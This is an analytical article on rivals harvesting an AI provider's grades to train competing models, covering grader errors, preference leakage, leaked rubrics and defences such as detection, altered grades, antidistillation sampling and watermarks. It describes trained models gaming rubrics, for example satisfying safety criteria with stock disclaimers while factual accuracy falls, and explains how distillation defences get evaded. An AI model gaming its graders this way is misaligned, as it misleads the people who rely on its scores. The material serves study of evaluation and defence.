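By the end of medical training with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, about two-thirds of the new credit was for criteria that the panel unanimously judged the model had not met. The model's HealthBench score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the score was still rising when training ended, at 0.316.

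The two graders made the same kinds of mistakes, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion (36.0 per cent of cases), when it implied the required point without stating it (34.6 per cent), or when it mentioned something related but different (29.4 per cent). In the warfarin example, "be careful with painkillers" might earn the five points for stating the bleeding risk.

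These results are a reason for caution about surrogates. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on a seemingly adequate 82.9 per cent of medical criteria, but the answers it graded had not been trained to score well with it. The agreement figures for JudgeStealer's surrogates also come from answers that had not been trained against them, so they are weak evidence of how reliable a surrogate would be as a reward.

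A better grader solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

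The likely reason is that 90.2 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while only 8.6 per cent concerned correctness or things to avoid, so the model could score higher by adding material than by checking it. Judges without a rubric may also undervalue thorough answers, and no human experts settled the disagreement. Still, the loss of factual correctness is hard to explain as a difference in taste. A rival that writes its own rubrics is responsible for gaps like these, and even a perfect grader would pass them on to the trained model.

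A rival can notice the problem without an expensive panel. Mahmoud and colleagues also had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked. A developer could therefore use it to decide when to stop training, but could not use GPT-4o-mini's score this way.

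### Values and safeguards

Anthropic argued in its February statement and on its help page that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A rival model trained only on grades for coding and medical answers isn't directly taught to refuse to help with a weapon. Other safeguards, such as separate filters that block dangerous requests, are outside the model, so training on its outputs can't copy them.

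But a rival can also ask for grades on safety. Suppose a user wants to stop taking warfarin without telling their doctor. One rubric might reward an answer for explaining the risk of a clot and urging the user to call the doctor first. Another might reward only complete instructions for stopping. A rival's model trained on Claude's grades would learn caution from the first rubric and the opposite from the second, if Claude agreed to apply it. Anthropic's constitutional training used the first kind of rubric, with Anthropic's own principles and grader.

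The format of the grade also affects how much of the grader's own values the rival's model picks up. A yes-or-no verdict on a narrow criterion leaves little room for those values. But a grader that gives one overall score may mark down a reckless answer even though no criterion mentions the danger. The rival's model could then inherit some of the provider's caution without the rival asking for it.

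The model may learn only to appear cautious. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that a standard disclaimer can satisfy a criterion that asks for a safety warning. In their medical run with the stronger grader, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent where the criteria required something to be present, but fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent where they concerned correctness or things to avoid.

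There is also some evidence that a grader can pass on traits unrelated to the answers it grades. Researchers call this subliminal learning, and first found it in models that picked up another model's favourite animal after being trained on text it had written, such as lists of numbers.

Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether scores alone could have this effect in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*. A small model wrote lists of numbers or invented words, and a grader scored each list by the probability it gave to that list. The grader was a copy of the same base model that had been made to favor one animal. They trained the small model on these scores with GRPO, repeated the run with a grader that favored a different animal, and compared the results.

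In 17 of 48 versions of the experiment, the model's preference moved towards the animal its grader favoured, at a 5 per cent false-discovery rate. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and in several versions the model's actual choices did not change. Kim and Choi then used graders that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and report that undesirable dispositions carried over to the trained model's answers too.

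*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with preference pairs. The grader and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, and the grader chose the best and worst of five number lists for DPO. The student's preference for the grader's favorite animal rose, and it fell when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected lists. The effect was weaker for pandas than for cats and lions.

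Neither experiment is close to what a rival would do with Claude. Both used the grader's internal probabilities, which contain far more detail than a written "7". In the main experiments, the grader and the student also started from the same base model. When Kim and Choi used graders from a different model family, they detected no transfer. They tested only small models, so this doesn't rule out transfer between large ones, but hidden traits are probably a minor concern when one company's model grades another's. There is little evidence on whether grades can pass a provider's safeguards to a rival, and much of it is indirect. A rival that wanted the safeguards could probably teach its model some of them with a suitable rubric, but it could also choose to leave those criteria out.

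### Preference leakage

A provider may use its own grader to compare its models with a rival's. Once the rival has trained on that grader or a copy of it, the grader's scores are no longer an independent measure of the rival's model.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a closely related bias in *Preference Leakage*. The term means that a grader favours a model because the model was trained on data from the grader or from a model related to it. The team had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of Mistral-7B on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the copies against one another.

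Suppose that GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60 per cent of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40 per cent. The average is 50 per cent, and GPT-4o's figure is 20 per cent above it. If Gemini favours its own student by as much, the leakage score for the pair is 20 per cent. The table gives the scores that Li and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Gemini under different conditions:

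| How the student learned | Who judged | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| From the grader's answers | The same model | 23.6% |
| From answers by a model trained on the grader's answers | The same model | 19.3–22.3% |
| From the grader's answers | A relative from the same series | 8.9% |
| From the grader's answers | A relative from a different series | 2.8% |
| From the grader's pairwise verdicts, with DPO | The same model | 5.2% |

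The last row is the closest to grade harvesting. In the symmetrical case, a score of 5.2 per cent would mean that one grader preferred its own student 52.6 per cent of the time and the other grader preferred that same student 47.4 per cent of the time. With copied answers, the figures would be about 62 and 38 per cent. Grades therefore seem to leak much less preference than answers do, at least after one round of DPO on stored pairs.

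Live rewards may pass on more, because the model has thousands of steps to adapt to the grader. Liu and colleagues saw signs of this in the two models they trained with OpenAI's graders, and the gap Yang and colleagues measured in medicine grew by 15 points over a single run.

The effect also varied widely between graders. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the score was −0.1 per cent with Mistral-7B and 1.7 per cent with a larger student, Qwen-2.5-14B. All the high scores came from pairs that included Gemini, so one unusually biased grader could account for much of the result. The main experiment had no human judges, so it shows that the graders disagreed in their students' favour but not which grader was right.

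Graders did not seem to recognise their students. When Li and colleagues asked them directly, they did little better than guessing and sometimes worse. A small classifier trained to do this identified the right one of three students 82.4 per cent of the time. Much of the bias came from surface features. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for a GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. A provider can't rely on asking its grader to ignore the resemblance, but rewriting all the answers in a common style before grading might help.

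### Leaked rubrics

A benchmark can lose its independence even if no one copies its grader. Some benchmarks keep their rubrics private so that developers can't train towards them, but a grader's rationale can reveal a criterion. For example, "States the bleeding risk but does not send the reader to a pharmacist" reveals two of the three warfarin criteria.

Leaked questions and leaked rubrics do different damage. A developer that knows the questions can prepare for them, but still has to work out what a good answer contains. A rubric describes what a good answer contains, and its general criteria, such as "recommends seeing a doctor when symptoms are serious", also apply to questions the developer has never seen.

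| What leaked | What the developer can do | How an evaluator could notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Prepare answers to them | Scores fall on new questions of the same kind | Write new questions |
| Rubrics for particular questions | Train the model to cover every listed point | Answers cover the listed points but miss equally important ones | Write new questions and rubrics |
| General rubric, or a copy of the grader | Train on any question to satisfy the same standard | Other graders or human experts give lower scores | Change the criteria or the grader |

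In Rezaei and colleagues' experiments, the weakest model with the rubric in its prompt scored well above the strongest without it, so a leak could put a weak model ahead of a strong one. This is close to a worst case, because a developer normally can't add the rubric to the prompt during someone else's test. The developer would have to train the model to meet the criteria without the rubric in its prompt, and such training recovered only a small part of the gain.

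Training towards a rubric isn't always cheating. If the rubric listed everything that makes an answer good, a model that learned to satisfy it would be better. Actual rubrics leave things out, as the panel's preference for the untrained model showed. A private rubric also tests whether a model mentions the bleeding risk on its own, but a model trained on the rubric may mention it only because it was listed.

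An accurate surrogate has much the same effect as a leaked general rubric, and may be worse because it can capture standards the provider never wrote down. Replacing the questions won't help, because the surrogate can also grade answers to the new ones.

### Two graders, two conclusions

Suppose a rival trains its model on a surrogate of the provider's grader, and the surrogate's average score for the model rises from 0.60 to 0.85. An independent panel of graders, not used in the training, scores the same answers, and its average rises from 0.60 to 0.68. Suppose also that the provider's own model scores 0.80 with the provider's grader and 0.76 with the panel.

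| Party | Scores it sees | What it would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rival | 0.60 to 0.85 from the surrogate | Training worked very well and should continue |
| Provider | About 0.85 from its own grader, if the surrogate is accurate, against 0.80 for its own model | The rival has overtaken it |
| Independent evaluator | 0.60 to 0.68 from the panel, against 0.76 for the provider's model | The rival has improved but is still behind |

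Only someone who sees both sets of scores can tell that something is wrong. The panel confirms 0.08 of the 0.25 gain, or about a third. The other 0.17 can't come from a constant difference in strictness, since both graders gave 0.60 at the start.

It could still be innocent, because the panel may use a narrower range of scores, which would make a real improvement look smaller. To check, the evaluator could find a model that was never trained on grades from the provider's grader or a copy of it, but that also scores 0.85 with the provider's grader. If the panel gives this model 0.68 as well, the panel's scale is probably just narrower, and the rival's gain may be real. If the panel gives it 0.82, most of the rival's extra gain probably came from fitting the grader.

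The final scores also don't show how the scores changed during training. The panel's score might have reached 0.72 halfway through training and then fallen, as Claude's did in Yang and colleagues' experiment. The rival would then have been better off stopping earlier, but it would have seen no reason to in the surrogate's score.

All of this assumes that the panel is independent. The panel in Mahmoud and colleagues' study agreed with medical and science experts about as well as such experts agree with one another, but its members came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A rival that had harvested grades from all three companies could have trained its model to score well with every member. The evaluator would then need human experts, or a grader whose grades the rival had never been able to collect.

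## Why grades are hard to protect

A provider that sells access to its model also sells grades, so it can't keep them secret. It can look for accounts that harvest grades, alter the grades it sends them, mark its outputs so it can recognise a copy, or withhold some information. Companies developed these defences mainly to protect answers and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A provider can hide the reasoning and still sell the answer, but a customer who asks for an evaluation is buying the grade.

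### Detection

A detector compares an account's requests with the patterns of earlier campaigns and flags accounts that look similar. Anthropic says the hallmarks of distillation are massive volume in a few areas, highly repetitive prompts, and content that is especially valuable for training. A prompt that may look harmless on its own is suspicious when tens of thousands of variations of it arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

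Honest grading has most of these hallmarks too. Suppose a hospital wants to test a chatbot on 200 medical questions. The chatbot's answers vary, so the hospital collects four answers to each question and sends 800 grading requests, all with the same instructions. It repeats the test for every new version, and the scores rise as the chatbot improves. A rival that uses the grades as rewards in GRPO also sends several answers to each prompt, sends new ones after each update, and sees its scores rise.

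Even if a provider knew that a customer was training a model on the grades, it couldn't see whether the result was a narrow tool that its terms allow or a competing chatbot.

Harvesting is also presumably rare among customers who use a model for grading, and this makes even an accurate detector unreliable. The share of its flags that are right is

s · p ÷ ( s · p + f · (1 − p) )

Suppose that one in 10,000 grading accounts is harvesting grades, and that a detector catches 95 per cent of harvesters but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest accounts. Among a million accounts, it would flag 95 of the 100 harvesters and 9,999 honest customers, so fewer than one in 100 flagged accounts would be harvesting.

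| False-alarm rate | Harvesters flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |
| 0.001% | 95 | 10 | 90.5% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because no provider has published what share of its grading customers harvest grades. If one in 100 did, about half the accounts the first detector flagged would belong to harvesters. But at one in 10,000, a provider that closed every flagged account would lose about 105 honest customers for each harvester it stopped.

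Evidence from several accounts can make it much easier to identify a harvester. Suppose payment records show that three accounts have the same owner, who has a one in 10,000 chance of being a harvester. Each flag multiplies the odds that the owner is harvesting by 0.95 ÷ 0.01, or 95. If the false alarms are independent, the probability rises to 0.9 per cent after one flag, 47 per cent after two and 98.8 per cent after three.

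False alarms from different accounts may not be independent. An evaluation company that runs the same legitimate test from three accounts will probably set off the same false alarm three times, so the second and third flags add little evidence. A different kind of evidence, such as a single payment card behind accounts in different names, is more useful because honest companies seldom have a reason to hide that their accounts belong together.

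Pooling can also reveal a campaign whose individual accounts look ordinary. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 exchanges per account, close to the 800 in the hospital's test.

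In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues call this a batch-level defence because it examines many related requests together, rather than treating each one separately as a response-level defence does. They suggest, citing Anthropic's February report, that batch-level defences could protect against the use of a closed model as a reward model. However, they think existing ones probably detect attacks only afterwards.

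Pooled evidence mostly helps detect deceptive access, such as accounts with false names or shared payment cards. A rival that collects grades in its own name through one account leaves neither of these signs, and it may not need many grades. Sun and colleagues copied GPT-5.4's grading with 600 scores, fewer than the hospital needs for one test. The anomaly detector they tried didn't flag their queries.

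### Altered grades

Instead of closing a suspected account, a provider can make the grades it sends to that account less useful. One advantage over a ban is that a harvester that doesn't know it has been caught has no reason to open a new account. The simplest method is to add random errors. For example, if the grader chooses the better of two answers, the provider could reverse one in ten of its choices at random.

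To see how little this protects, count a verdict for the first answer as +1 and a verdict for the second as −1. If the grader prefers the first answer 60 per cent of the time, the average verdict is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. After the reversals, the first answer wins 58 per cent of the time and the average is 0.16, which is 0.8 times as large. In general, reversing a share ε of the verdicts multiplies the average by 1 − 2ε. The random variation in an average of n verdicts shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, so a harvester can measure the weaker preference equally well by collecting

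1 ÷ (1 − 2ε)² = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2)² ≈ 1.56

times as many verdicts. This is a good approximation when the two answers are close in quality. When the grader would otherwise be perfectly consistent, the reversals add variation that wasn't there before, so the formula is less reliable.

| Verdicts reversed | Verdicts the harvester needs | Wrong verdicts added for an honest user |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.23 times as many | 1 in 20 |
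| 10% | 1.56 times as many | 1 in 10 |
| 20% | 2.78 times as many | 1 in 5 |
| 30% | 6.25 times as many | 3 in 10 |
| 40% | 25 times as many | 2 in 5 |

If one in ten verdicts were reversed, a harvester would need 15,625 of them to match 10,000 unreversed ones. At the GPT-4o price used earlier, the cost would rise from about $29 to $45.

A large honest customer could make up for the errors in the same way. If it wants to know which of two chatbots is better on average, it can ask more questions. But a pharmacy might use a grader to check each reply about warfarin before a patient sees it. The pharmacy needs every grade to be right, and collecting more grades on other replies doesn't help. Random errors therefore do the most harm to customers who rely on individual grades, while a harvester with a large training set can average out much of the damage.

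Filtering is an exception. Suppose that a fifth of a rival model's answers are good and that the grader passes only those. If the provider reverses one verdict in ten, 18 good answers and 8 bad ones will pass out of every 100 graded. Nearly a third of the rival's training data will be bad, and grading more answers once each won't change that share.

Errors that always go in the same direction are harder to remove. If a provider's grader always gave a higher score to answers that left out the bleeding risk, more grades would only teach the rival's model to leave it out more reliably. Wang and colleagues showed that planted biases like this can do real damage, but they added a very large bonus to the scores, and a provider would need a bias small enough to escape notice.

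The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the company doing it gains less. The agencies also say that the Chinese companies distilling American models have sophisticated ways of checking what they collect for such countermeasures.

The greater problem is the harm to customers the provider wrongly suspects. If the hospital received false grades that favoured answers without a bleeding warning, it might release the more dangerous of two chatbots. If the provider closed the hospital's account instead, the hospital would at least know that something was wrong. With the first detector in the table, about 105 honest customers would receive false grades for every harvester. The provider could wait for much stronger evidence, but by then it could close the account with little risk of a mistake.

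### Antidistillation sampling

Antidistillation sampling applies a similar idea to written answers. A language model gives every possible next token a probability before choosing one. The provider shifts these probabilities towards tokens that it expects to harm a model trained on the text, while trying to keep the answer useful. It estimates the harm using a stand-in for the rival's model. Larger shifts harm the rival's model more, but they also make the provider's own answers worse.

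Earlier studies had generally tested such defences immediately after training a student model on the altered text. Javaheri and colleagues argued that a capable rival would then use reinforcement learning, which could improve the model further. They first compared distillation with reinforcement learning on three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K, Minerva Math and MATH500). Reinforcement learning gave better results for every model except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though the researchers tested the combination only on models with at most 3 billion parameters.

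They explain the result with a measure called pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model with a pass@1 of 5 per cent has a pass@64 of 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96 per cent, if the attempts are independent. Distillation raised pass@k more for large k, so the student could solve more problems given enough attempts. Reinforcement learning then made those solutions more frequent. Copied answers and grades complement each other in much the same way.

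For the test of antidistillation sampling, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters taught one with 0.5 billion. The researchers used three levels of distortion:

| Distortion | Relative loss in the teacher's performance | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Almost as good as with unaltered answers |
| Mild | 30% | Almost as good as with unaltered answers |
| High | 86% | Still clearly worse |

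All three levels made the student worse immediately after distillation. Reinforcement learning then removed most of the difference at the low and mild levels, and those students also did better than one trained by reinforcement learning alone. The high level caused lasting damage, but only because it had ruined the teacher's answers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10 per cent loss would probably be unacceptable to a provider.

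The experiment shows that altered answers are weak protection against a rival with a reliable reward. The rewards came from mathematics problems with known answers, so a student that had learned a bad habit from the altered text received lower rewards until it dropped the habit. A rival training a model to give medical advice may not have known answers to check against. If it also used the provider's grades as rewards, and the provider had altered those too, reinforcement learning would strengthen the distortion instead of removing it, though the experiment did not test this case.

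Altering grades might therefore do more lasting damage than altering answers. But a rival with an adequate grader of its own could avoid much of this damage. The models in the experiment were also far smaller than those a large competitor would train.

### Watermarks

A watermark leaves the grade intact and instead tries to show where a copied model came from. In one common method, the provider uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes tokens from one half slightly more likely. Someone with the key can count how often a text uses the favoured half. For a text of T tokens, with g from the favoured half, the test score is

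z = (2g − T) ÷ √T

A 100-token rationale with 72 tokens from the favoured half scores (144 − 100) ÷ 10 = 4.4, which passes the threshold of 4 in Sun and colleagues' test. A one-token grade can score at most 1.

A provider could combine many grades to get a higher watermark detection score, but it can barely vary each one. If the grader gives an 8 a probability of 97 per cent and a 7 the remaining 3 per cent, the choice has only about 0.2 bits of entropy. Returning a 7 more often would strengthen the watermark, but it would also make the grades wrong. The provider can use its secret key to choose between 7 and 8 without reducing the quality of the grade only when the grader is undecided between them.

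Such a pattern might help prove that stored grades came from the provider, if the provider ever saw them. It would be much harder to find in a surrogate. Choices made with the key look random to anyone without it, so a surrogate would learn the grader's general standards but not the pattern.

If a rival uses the scores as rewards, its final model may never train on the grader's text. In that case, even a strong watermark in the rationales would not pass directly into the model. Watermarks are more promising for surrogates that learn to write rationales, but Javaheri and colleagues note that text watermarks often fail when someone rephrases the text.

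### Withheld information

A provider can give customers less to copy. The probability of each token is the easiest thing to withhold, and most customers wouldn't miss it, although some of the experiments described earlier relied on it.

Hiding rationales hurts customers more. It would probably make a copy less accurate, since explanations clearly helped Sun and colleagues' surrogate match GPT-5.4's comparisons. But honest customers use rationales to find mistakes in the grading and improve their products. A hospital that learns only that its chatbot scored 5 out of 10 doesn't know whether to add a warning or correct a dose.

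Providers have already accepted a similar trade-off for reasoning. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google show customers summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full text. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after reinforcement learning, these summaries gave little protection against copying in mathematics. In OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security, however, student models with the exact reasoning still did better than those with summaries after light reinforcement learning, according to O’Shei (2026) in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*. The difference may come from the tasks, the models or the amount of reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much protection summaries give in general.

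O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to read it to notice when an automated process is going wrong. The same objection applies to rationales, which may be a customer's only way to check a grade without regrading the answer.

A provider could also make the scores less precise. In the warfarin example, answers E, A, B and C scored 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If the provider returned only pass or fail, with a pass mark of 0.7, E and A would pass and B and C would fail. In GRPO, the four answers' advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training would still move the model towards the two better answers but would no longer favour E over A.

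Less precise scores also produce more ties. If each answer has a one in five chance of passing, the chance that four answers all get the same verdict is

0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴ ≈ 0.41

The rival would learn nothing from 41 per cent of its groups. With 16 answers in each group, that would fall to about 3 per cent, so the rival could largely solve the problem by paying for more grades. Even without more grades, it might lose only a little, since Zhang and colleagues gained little from finer scores. Honest customers would also lose information, because they couldn't see a chatbot improve from 0.7 to 0.9.

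Even making grades less precise may have little effect when the grader judges a rubric one criterion at a time, because a provider can't make "met" or "not met" any less precise without refusing to answer.

Refusing all grading requests would stop harvesting, but such requests would be hard to separate from ordinary use, such as asking which of two drafts is better or whether an essay meets an assignment. Refusals are more practical for dangerous subjects. Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against many cybersecurity requests, and Javaheri and colleagues consider this a sensible trade-off between security and usefulness.

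Safeguards on one model don't stop a rival from using another. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that Zhipu tried to obtain cybersecurity skills from Fable 5, found that the safeguards made its attempts less effective, and then turned to an older Claude model and one from another company. This appears to be the project in which Claude Opus 4.6 graded another American model's solutions. If so, Fable 5's safeguards didn't prevent Zhipu from getting grades from Opus 4.6.

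### Measures in use

Anthropic listed its main countermeasures in February 2026. It had built classifiers to detect suspicious traffic and tools to find coordinated groups of accounts. It was sharing technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It had also tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which harvesters had often used to open fraudulent accounts. It was still developing ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation without making them worse for ordinary customers.

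OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of classifiers, API restrictions, model training and investigations into coordinated activity. It says that one model can learn from another's "judgments about which answers are better and why", which covers both grades and rationales, but it particularly emphasises protecting the models' hidden reasoning. In an internal test, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier prompt 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had newer safeguards. The test did not measure whether anyone could copy the models' grading.

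In their September advisory, the three American agencies recommend detection, information sharing and altered responses. They tell companies to watch for accounts whose use is high for their subscription, new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and traffic on the scale of a large business. These signs would help against a campaign of millions of exchanges but would be less useful for protecting grades, because an honest customer may open an account just to run a large evaluation, and a harvester may need only a few hundred scores.

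The agencies also want model providers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see, since a campaign may be spread across several of them. The White House had already promised in its April memorandum to share information about distillation and help companies coordinate. Lawfare said it was "underwhelmed" by the specific actions. Sharing could strengthen the evidence against accounts with hidden connections, but it would require companies to exchange information about customers, most of whom are probably honest.

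### The reported fall of up to 99 per cent

In October 2026, The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, a report from the Indian news agency ANI, said in its headline that Anthropic had cut data harvesting by up to 99 per cent. The claim comes from Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, which said early evidence suggested a reduction of "around 90 to 99%". The headline used only the upper end of that range, but ten times as much data still gets out after a 90 per cent reduction as after a 99 per cent one.

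*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes Anthropic's finding that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic did not report a similar figure for grades. A reply of "8" contains no reasoning tokens, so if a rival switched entirely from collecting reasoning to collecting grades, this measure would fall to zero. The figure also excludes any extraction that Anthropic didn't detect.

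The measures behind the fall also mostly concern reasoning. Anthropic limited how reasoning can move between accounts and introduced a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it. New accounts can no longer edit Claude's earlier context, and customers who keep trying to extract reasoning face lower usage limits. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks. CNN Chile reports that it has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours. Even a ban within two hours could come too late to stop a small grade harvest, since someone who requested one score every five seconds would have 600 after 50 minutes.

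These measures forced some developers to update their software, and Anthropic says they led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also says it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new defences, so the reduction may not last.

Anthropic reports that the safeguards wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. A rate that low is plausible for safeguards that protect reasoning, because ordinary customers seldom need Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning. But they routinely ask for grades, so a classifier that looked for grading requests would mostly find legitimate ones.
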